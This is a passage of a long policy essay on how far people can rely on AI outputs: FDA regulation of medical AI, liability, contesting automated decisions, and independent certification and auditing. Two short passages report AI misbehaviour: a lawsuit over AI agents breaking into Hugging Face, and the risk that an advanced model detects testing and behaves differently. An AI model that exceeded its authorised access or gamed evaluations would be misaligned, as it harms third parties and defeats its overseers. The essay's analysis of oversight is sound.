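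Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That September, the FDA published guidance on which software counts as a device, and Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) noted that AI sepsis warnings should count. The agency has also authorised a sepsis product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a page in a database of FDA-reviewed devices, the product is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and doctors should not rely on it alone. This is a much narrower use than monitoring every patient in a hospital, and it better reflects what the software can do if it works best once a doctor suspects sepsis.

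The next company with a sepsis tool may be able to use Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate and apply through 510(k). The tool would have to meet the FDA's rules for that type of product, so it matters a great deal whether those rules require a test in hospitals new to the developer.

### Should medical AI count as a drug?

Kim thinks the FDA could solve many of these problems by regulating medical AI as a drug. An engineer can work out from a catheter's width and strength where a doctor could safely use it. But nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its chemistry, or a neural network's behaviour from its design, so both have to be tested in practice. London made a similar argument about aspirin and lithium, mainly to defend opaque systems, whereas Kim uses it to demand more testing from companies.

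The tests needn't cost as much as drug trials. Developers can try many models on the same set of patient records, and they don't need to involve patients until the last stage, when doctors use the product in practice.

Kim admits drug regulation is an imperfect fit for AI. The FDA's drug reviewers would have to learn about AI, and they would share responsibility for many products with the reviewers who handle ordinary software. Each new version of a model might need a new application. AI may also change until it no longer resembles a drug. For these reasons, Kim would prefer a new FDA centre for medical AI in the long run.

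The FDA authorised 235 AI devices in 2024, several times the number of new drugs it approves in a typical year, and many of the devices do fairly minor jobs. Kim complains that software for analysing snoring is in the same risk class as software for assessing strokes. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for the stroke software, but a full trial of the snoring software would probably waste money.

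One of Kim's more modest suggestions seems more worthwhile. Before an AI product could claim equivalence to an older one, it would have to match the older product's performance on recent data that had not been used in training. This would keep 510(k) but make claims of equivalence meaningful. It would not help if the older product was no good, so the FDA would still need proper trials for the first product of each important type.

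Doctors may end up using even a well-tested product for a job other than its intended one. Kim discusses stroke software that is meant only to alert a doctor to urgent scans. If its alerts are usually right, busy doctors may start treating them as a diagnosis, and perhaps no alert as an all-clear. Doctors use drugs for unapproved purposes too, but the original trials at least established a safe dose, and AI has no equivalent of that.

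### The people around the software

Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue that software's effects depend much more than a drug's on staffing, training and routine, so regulators should assess the whole system of people and software. A drug-style trial would not solve this problem. Their paper, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, cites software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American health insurance schemes paid doctors extra to use it, but a large study found that doctors read mammograms no better with it, and in some ways worse.

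An update that looks like an improvement can do harm. Gerke and colleagues discuss an alarm that warns when a patient is about to become unstable. A new version might catch just as many cases, with no more false alarms, and give 15 minutes' more warning. But nurses who respond to the earlier alarm may find a patient who seems well, and after a few such alarms they may stop hurrying. The update would still pass a change control plan that tested only the software.

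A regulator might approve a product because doctors can overrule it, but that safeguard does little if insurers pay only for the treatment the product recommends.

Under the fullest version of this view, the FDA would approve a product for one hospital at a time, with named users and regular reassessment. Britain already licenses individual clinics to carry out certain fertility treatments. Gerke and colleagues accept that doing this for all medical AI isn't feasible, because regulators lack the staff and expertise, and the FDA has traditionally not regulated how doctors practise medicine. They suggest starting with more training for users, more study of how staff react to the software, and trials in the places where hospitals will use it.

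Their argument limits Kim's proposal without refuting it. A trial in five hospitals would include the doctors and nurses there, and would reveal far more than a test on old scans. But the effect of a sepsis alarm depends far more on the hospital using it than the effect of a blood pressure tablet does. If one alert in eight is real, a ward with a spare nurse might benefit from checking all eight patients, while on an overstretched ward the same alerts could take nurses away from sicker patients.

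A hospital could deal with some of this itself by running a sepsis alarm silently for three months and comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. With 5,000 admissions and Michigan's rate of sepsis, it would see more than 300 cases, easily enough to notice if the alarm was missing two-thirds of them. It would then need a second trial with the alerts turned on to learn how nurses respond to them.

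### What the FDA leaves to doctors

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises doctors and on general wellness products. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) quotes the agency as aiming to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026) reports that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, the day after it issued the first versions of the revised guidance.

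The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when such software escapes regulation as a device. Under a 2016 law, it has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace her judgement.
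- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alarms fail, partly because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review anything. According to the FDA's guidance, automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

The FDA's main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking and test results, though the rules still apply if the software predicts her risk over the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics had complained that the 2022 guidance added conditions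 not in the law.

The last of the four conditions matters most, but the evidence is weak for its assumption that a regulator doesn't need to check the software if a doctor can check its recommendations. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than ten minutes per case and could consult other sources. The FDA recommends telling doctors how the developers tested the software and what data they used. This would help a doctor decide how far to rely on the software, but it wouldn't necessarily help her spot a mistake about a particular patient.

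### What it leaves to patients

Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, and the FDA says it meets the definition of a device. In practice, the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for many low-risk products. *General Wellness* (2026) says the agency does not intend to examine products like fitness trackers and sleep apps as long as they make no medical claims. It also warns that a product can fall under this policy without anyone having shown that it is safe or effective.

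The policy can cover a watch that estimates blood pressure if the maker intends it only for wellness and has validated any figures that look like clinical readings. The watch may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. The woman with high blood pressure could therefore take a tablet that the FDA has examined closely while wearing a watch that it has never examined, though both apparently concern her blood pressure. She shouldn't change her dose because of the watch. Sandalow and colleagues warn that consumers may not realise that the FDA has not reviewed such products. They also warn that some companies design their products to stay outside the FDA's rules.

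General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a chatbot for general use may not be selling a medical device, even if thousands of people ask it about their rashes.

The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate generative AI that counts as a device. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for advice on assessing the risks of these products, testing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments, and the commenters disagreed widely. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would judge a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*,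 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over software that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

Both of the FDA's questions are sensible, but the second is hard to answer for a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can list in advance what patients will ask it.

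## What makes a provider accountable enough to rely on?

If the chatbot is wrong about the home office, the man can't make it pay his penalty, because it has no money. Punishing it would also be pointless. The obvious answer is to hold its provider responsible, though some philosophers doubt that this works, because the provider doesn't fully understand the chatbot either.

### Answering for a system that nobody understands

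Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, as Hardwig's physicists did. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that scientists cope by trusting people whom others can blame for fraud or carelessness. This account also covers instruments. A biologist doesn't need to understand her microscope as long as somebody does and answers for how it works.

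Koskinen argues that machine learning breaks this chain because the computations are too fast and complicated for anyone to follow, including the developers. For example, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers mistake almost any scene for a toaster, and it is not entirely clear why this worked. Koskinen thinks nobody can take full responsibility for a classifier's output without knowing what the classifier is responding to.

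Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's condition is too strict. Parents often have to answer for what their three-year-old does, though they may have no idea why. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking, yet we hold them responsible for their papers. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably. He also warns that Koskinen's condition could let an AI company escape responsibility by building something it didn't understand.

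That warning is persuasive, but it doesn't resolve all of Koskinen's worry. Taking responsibility for a mistake can mean paying for it or explaining it, and a provider may be able to pay without being able to explain. The man with the tax return mostly needs the money, whereas OQ needed the explanation. Peters' own condition is also quite demanding, since a company that lets anyone download and alter its model can no longer monitor or control what the model does.

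In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann places responsibility with the researchers who test a system. He argues that biologists can rely on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly, whether or not anybody understands what it learned. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) objects that while reliability may be enough for knowledge, science also aims at understanding. This objection matters far more to biologists than to someone filling in a tax return.

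### Trusting the rules

A provider that can take responsibility may still avoid it, so users need some reason to think that somebody will hold the provider to account. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that this is all ordinary people should have to think about. Most researchers who study trust in AI assume a user who examines a system, weighs the risk and decides whether to use it. Knowles and Richards think the public can't do this, because people often don't know that they are dealing with AI, they lack the expertise to assess it, and there are far too many systems to keep up with.

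People subject to an automated decision often can't refuse it. Someone who distrusts a restaurant can eat elsewhere, which gives the restaurant a reason to improve. OQ had no such power over SCHUFA, because SCHUFA's customer was the bank.

According to Knowles and Richards, the public can trust a system of rules that visibly works. Companies would document how they built and tested their AI, and outside experts would read the documents, though whether those experts can stay independent is a separate problem. The experts would need an agreed way of measuring things like fairness, a body of past rulings to keep their decisions consistent, and the legal power to act on what they found. People would also have to see companies face consequences for breaking the rules, because rules soon stop mattering if nobody enforces them.

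Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because it implies that people need to understand the system to be safe from it. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards says that people don't routinely worry about food, aviation or medicines because they trust that a system regulates them and punishes breaches. This oversimplifies somewhat, since many Americans take prescription drugs without much confidence in the agencies that regulate them.

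The argument also seems only to move the problem, since a person who can't judge a chatbot may be no better at judging the body that inspects it. Koskinen points out that even in science, checks such as peer review depend on trusting the people who do them. The problem is worse if regulators don't understand what they regulate, and Knowles and Richards remark that Facebook's hearings in Congress showed how little politicians understood the technology.

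Still, judging a regulator is easier than judging a chatbot. There are thousands of AI systems and only a few regulators, and a regulator leaves a record that people can read without technical knowledge. They can see which companies it has punished and whether it has ever acted against a powerful one. Journalists and opposition politicians have good reasons to look for its failures, and only one of them needs to find a failure and publicize it.

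But visible enforcement can mislead. A regulator may have few dramatic punishments to show because it prevents most accidents, or may look busy because it fines small firms while ignoring large ones. Knowles and Richards believe that trying to earn trust makes an organisation more trustworthy, though the effort might only improve its publicity. A regulator's actions are more informative when doing nothing would have been easier, as when California barred Waymo from freeways despite the company's excellent overall record.

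### Somebody to claim from

Accountability has several parts, and a provider can have some without the others. The most basic part is that an injured person can identify who is responsible.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot had linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

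Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to think one part less accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

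The ruling gives people a good reason to rely on a company's chatbot about that company's own policies, but it helps the man with the tax return much less. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and Moffatt was its customer, while the provider of a general chatbot probably never claimed to be a tax adviser and may tell users to check important answers. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

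When several companies have worked on a product, each may blame the others. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people choose which of the liable companies to claim from. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. If a faulty component caused the harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's, and the two companies then divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

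Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers decide who oversees serious risks, who is responsible for managing them, who helps to monitor them and who checks that the others do their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that these people must have enough money, staff and information. This should help users indirectly, because an engineer who finds a dangerous fault will know who has to deal with it.

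### Finding out about faults

A company is unlikely to face consequences for a fault that nobody hears about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, therefore requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report them within 72 hours.

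These duties resemble a drug company's duty to pass on reports of side effects, but they are much narrower. They are meant for disasters and near-disasters, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people the same wrong answer about home offices, its provider would not have to report it to either state.

Under the EU directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document, but the company can't cite them as a reason to disclose nothing. If the company doesn't disclose what it should, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

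### Contesting a decision

Someone like OQ may care more about changing the decision than about suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that seriously affect people and involve no human. Where it allows them for a contract or with the person's consent, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

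A CJEU ruling in February 2025 made this last right more useful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used CK's data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that saying how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the credit agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose to CK.

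An explanation of this sort requires only running the system again with one fact changed, not understanding how it works inside. Koskinen's problem is therefore less serious for people who want to contest a decision than for scientists who want to know why a prediction is true.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems. But amendments have since delayed a core part of the Act, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the GDPR is safer to rely on for now.

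A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer just looks at the same score and agrees with it. The experiments on automation bias suggest this will happen quite often. A useful reviewer needs permission to overrule the system and evidence that did not come from it, such as the applicant's payslips.

### Getting compensation

Compensation reduces what a user loses by relying on a bad output, and it gives the provider a reason to avoid producing one. The EU directive will treat software, including AI, as a product, just like physical goods. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless.

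With AI, the last step could be almost impossible. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court will then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI works. A company may have to pay for a failure that nobody fully understands, which is roughly what Peters wanted.

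Under the directive, a company also can't exclude liability through its terms and conditions or make an unsafe product count as safe by adding a warning. As long as the company controls the software, it remains liable for faults introduced by its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. AI companies may try to use this defence for behaviour that nobody foresaw, although according to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

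The main weakness is in the kinds of harm that count, as these examples show.

| What goes wrong | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Faulty software makes an insulin pump give an overdose | Yes, for the injury |
| A faulty AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless they can get them back free of charge |
| A faulty AI agent deletes a firm's records | No, because the firm used them for work |
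| A chatbot's wrong answer leads to a tax penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A credit score wrongly costs someone a loan | No, for the same reason |

Bad medical advice is a harder case. In 2021 the CJEU considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The CJEU held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new product liability directive likewise excludes information, but it counts software as a product. If a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the right dose, a court will have to decide whether the software or the information caused the harm.

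Financial losses are likely to grow as AI agents start to handle people's money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. Other laws may sometimes help, as they helped Moffatt, but they usually require proof that somebody was at fault.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act is mostly about preventing harm, and someone who has already lost money needs a way to get it back.

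Even the rules Europe has agreed on may take effect late, because each country has to pass its own version. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A provider could also promise to compensate customers for its mistakes. If a chatbot gets 2% of tax questions wrong and each mistake costs $1,000, a provider that promised to cover the loss would pay an average of $20 per question. A rival that was wrong 10% of the time would pay $100. Making such a promise is therefore evidence of accuracy, even for customers who have never seen a test result. The evidence is weaker if most mistakes stay hidden. If only one in ten came to light, the worse provider would pay $10 per question, which it might accept in order to look trustworthy.

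### Penalties that change conduct

Many people who suffer a small loss never claim compensation, so compensation alone may not make a provider more careful. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $10 million and a regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out. The fine would need to be more than $100 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company it covers.

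Bad publicity and lawsuits may cost such a company much more than the fine. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not decided the case, so it is too early to say how well existing law protects the public from such failures.

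### The Post Office and its computer

From 1999, the UK Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to cover it. Bugs in Horizon created some of these shortfalls, and many people paid back thousands of pounds they had never taken. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon's figures, and some went to prison. In its first report, in 2025, the public inquiry said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

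The law made it hard for the sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule because it was awkward to apply, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters did not have the evidence about Horizon's faults that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

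Lee Castleton rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

The presumption would have been dangerous even if Horizon had been very reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 branches each submit 50 sets of accounts a year, and the system creates a false shortfall in one set out of every 10,000, or 50 a year. If sub-postmasters also steal money 50 times a year, half of the shortfalls are false, even though the system gets 99.99% of accounts right. A court that knows only that the system usually works cannot tell which sub-postmasters stole money.

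The errors came to light because the victims found one another. The Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, helped start a campaign group. In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters won a civil case against the Post Office. It had to disclose records of known faults, and the judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls. The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went on bringing the case.

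The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions from the Post Office Horizon scandal in 2021. In May 2024, after a television drama had made the scandal famous, Parliament overturned hundreds more at once. The government has paid large sums in compensation, and in January 2025 it asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

Engineers at Fujitsu could investigate Horizon's bugs, so the system was not opaque in Koskinen's sense. They knew about some of the bugs during the prosecutions, but this did not protect the sub-postmasters because nobody made the Post Office tell the courts.

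### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme had an even simpler flaw. From 2015 it compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with their tax records, to check whether the government had overpaid them. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. If people couldn't supply better information, the system spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights.

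A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The system would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work, and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to prove the calculation wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The system worked as officials had designed it, and anyone could have followed the arithmetic. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful.

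People could appeal, and some won. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings in those cases and did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court then. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people in the same position didn't hear about them. The scheme continued for two more years, until Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded that it was invalid.

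The government then agreed to refund the money. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Much of this harm could have been avoided if the first successful appeal had obliged the government to look for everyone else with the same kind of debt. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agency's appeals process should therefore ask what the agency must do for other people after one person wins.

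## What can an independent certificate tell a user?

Refunds, fines and appeals mostly come after someone has lost money. The man with the tax return would like to know before he files whether the chatbot is any good. He can't test it properly himself, and he has reason to discount the provider's own claims about it. The obvious solution is certification, in which a body other than the provider formally states that a product meets a specified standard.

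How much he would learn from a certificate depends on details that rarely fit on a badge. The table compares two hypothetical certificates for his chatbot.

| | A useful certificate | A nearly worthless one |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Answers at least 98% of self-employed people's questions about expenses correctly | "Trustworthy AI" |
| Version | The model released on 3 March | The company's chatbot |
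| Evidence | 3,000 recent customer questions, marked by accountants | "Extensive testing" |
| Assessor's access | Chose the questions and put them to the live service | Read results that the provider supplied |
| Payment | A central fund, which also chose the assessor | The provider, which chose the assessor |
| Duration | One year, or until the model or the tax rules change | No end date |
| Withdrawal | The assessor can revoke it and must announce this publicly | Nobody is responsible |

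The claim matters most, because no test could show that a claim like "Trustworthy AI" was false. The last two rows matter too, because a neglected certificate can mislead people for years. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck the sites every year. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to those sites could not tell that the seal was out of date.

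### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 70% of tax chatbots are sound, meaning that they really do meet the standard, and that an assessor passes 95% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, gives the chance that a chatbot with a certificate is sound:

P(sound | pass) = (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + q × 0.3)

Here q is the share of unsound chatbots that pass. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 700 are sound, and 665 of those pass. If q is 20%, 60 of the 300 unsound ones also pass, so 665 of the 725 certified chatbots are sound, or about 92%. If q is 80%, 240 unsound ones pass, and only about 73% of the certified chatbots are sound. The man was already 70% confident, so the second certificate barely raises his confidence.

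Even if the lenient assessor passed every sound chatbot, the figure would rise only to about 74%. A certificate is valuable mainly because some products fail to get one, so it helps to know how often an assessor refuses.

Providers can also weaken a strict test by taking it repeatedly. If a provider can try three assessors and publish only a pass, and each assessor independently passes 20% of unsound chatbots, about 49% of them will get a certificate. A pass then raises the man's confidence to about 83% instead of 92%. A public register of every attempt, including failures, would prevent this.

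The 70% starting figure should describe the providers that apply for certificates, who may be worse than average. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had TRUSTe's seal with those that didn't, using separate data on which sites sent spam or spread harmful software. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites presumably had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. Sites with a stricter rival's seal seemed to be better than average. If only 40% of the chatbots whose providers apply are sound, even a chatbot that passes the strict assessor has a 76% chance of being sound.

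### Why assessors may pass too many

In most certification schemes, the company that wants a certificate chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor that refuses too many certificates will lose customers to a more lenient one. An assessment is itself a credence good, since the people who rely on it usually can't tell a careful assessor from a careless one until there is a scandal. The risk that its seal will lose value by appearing on bad products therefore does less than it should to keep an assessor strict.

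*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews inspections and audits in other industries. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and they favour lenient inspectors when they can choose. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Other work suggests that financial auditors do worse audits for clients who might buy other services from them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, which overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

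This can happen even when assessors are honest. Some psychologists argue that it is almost impossible to stay impartial once you are closely involved with a client's interests. A careful assessor may give a good customer the benefit of the doubt on every borderline question and sincerely believe each judgement was fair.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditing arrangements can matter. Certain industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report them to the state regulator. Each plant used to hire its own auditor, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors were skipping measurements.

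Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
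- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeat readings.

Repeat measurements at the other plants showed that, under the old system, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of their readings for this pollutant fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

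The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't just have come from better auditors joining the scheme.

These results make the Bayes example less hypothetical. Under the old rules, about 56% of readings were actually within the limit. If auditors never failed a plant that complied, only about 66% of the readings they passed were actually within it. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives about 92%.

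Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in their waste water. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and those plants improved the most. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

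Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But random assignment would probably do little if the auditor could still take a bribe without much risk of a repeat visit, so copying one rule may not bring most of the benefit.

Much of this could work for a chatbot. A central fund could choose the accountants who mark the chatbot's answers, and a second team could mark a fifth of the answers again without telling the first team which. An assessment of whether a company manages its risks well would be harder to repeat, because two competent assessors might honestly disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which even food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the rules, though training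 and peer review helped.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in dozens of countries. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP chose and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system and design documents. PIP could then label its implants with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European rules.

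The documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

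The manufacturer deceived TÜV Rheinland too, but a certificate is of little use if it protects people only when the manufacturer is honest. The company's invoices could have revealed the deception, because it was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold, but TÜV Rheinland never examined them. In 2017 the CJEU held that a notified body had no general duty to examine a manufacturer's business records, test its devices or make unannounced visits, but did have to act on signs that something was wrong.

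Paying the inspectors from a central fund probably would not have been enough to prevent this, since an impartial inspector who read the same documents and made the same announced visits could also have missed the fraud. The inspectors needed to take an implant off the shelf and test its contents. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit such manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

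TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's description of how it made the implants, but the women and their surgeons took the CE mark as assurance about the implants themselves.

### Getting access to AI systems

Auditors of AI products have sometimes seen even less. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a consultancy to audit its product. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent tests of the data or models. HireVue also controlled publicity about the results and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Pymetrics, another company that sells hiring software, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask.

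Outsiders who work without a company's permission can choose their own questions, but the company can shut them out. Facebook sent a legal demand to New York University researchers studying how its advertising worked, and Instagram threatened a German group studying its algorithm. So the people with the best access to a system have often depended on the company, and the most independent researchers have had to study it from outside.

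Raji and colleagues consider auditors' limited access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. They reject the usual excuse that access would reveal trade secrets, because every other type of audit they examined gives the auditor some confidential information. They recommend an oversight board that would vet auditors and set the rules on independence. A regulator or accrediting body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay the auditor. A register would hold a report on every audit, and outsiders could read at least a summary.

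An assessor can test a model without receiving a copy of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests face recognition systems by having companies run them through an interface that protects the models. But although NIST was independent and had access to the systems, for years it didn't check whether they made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. When it did, in 2019, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

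An inspector with access to a system may still not see how it normally behaves. A PIP employee could hide the industrial silicone because he knew when the inspectors were coming, and an advanced AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

### Europe's reliance on self-assessment

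Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education and credit scoring, but not an ordinary chatbot that answers tax questions. In most cases, the company does the assessment itself.

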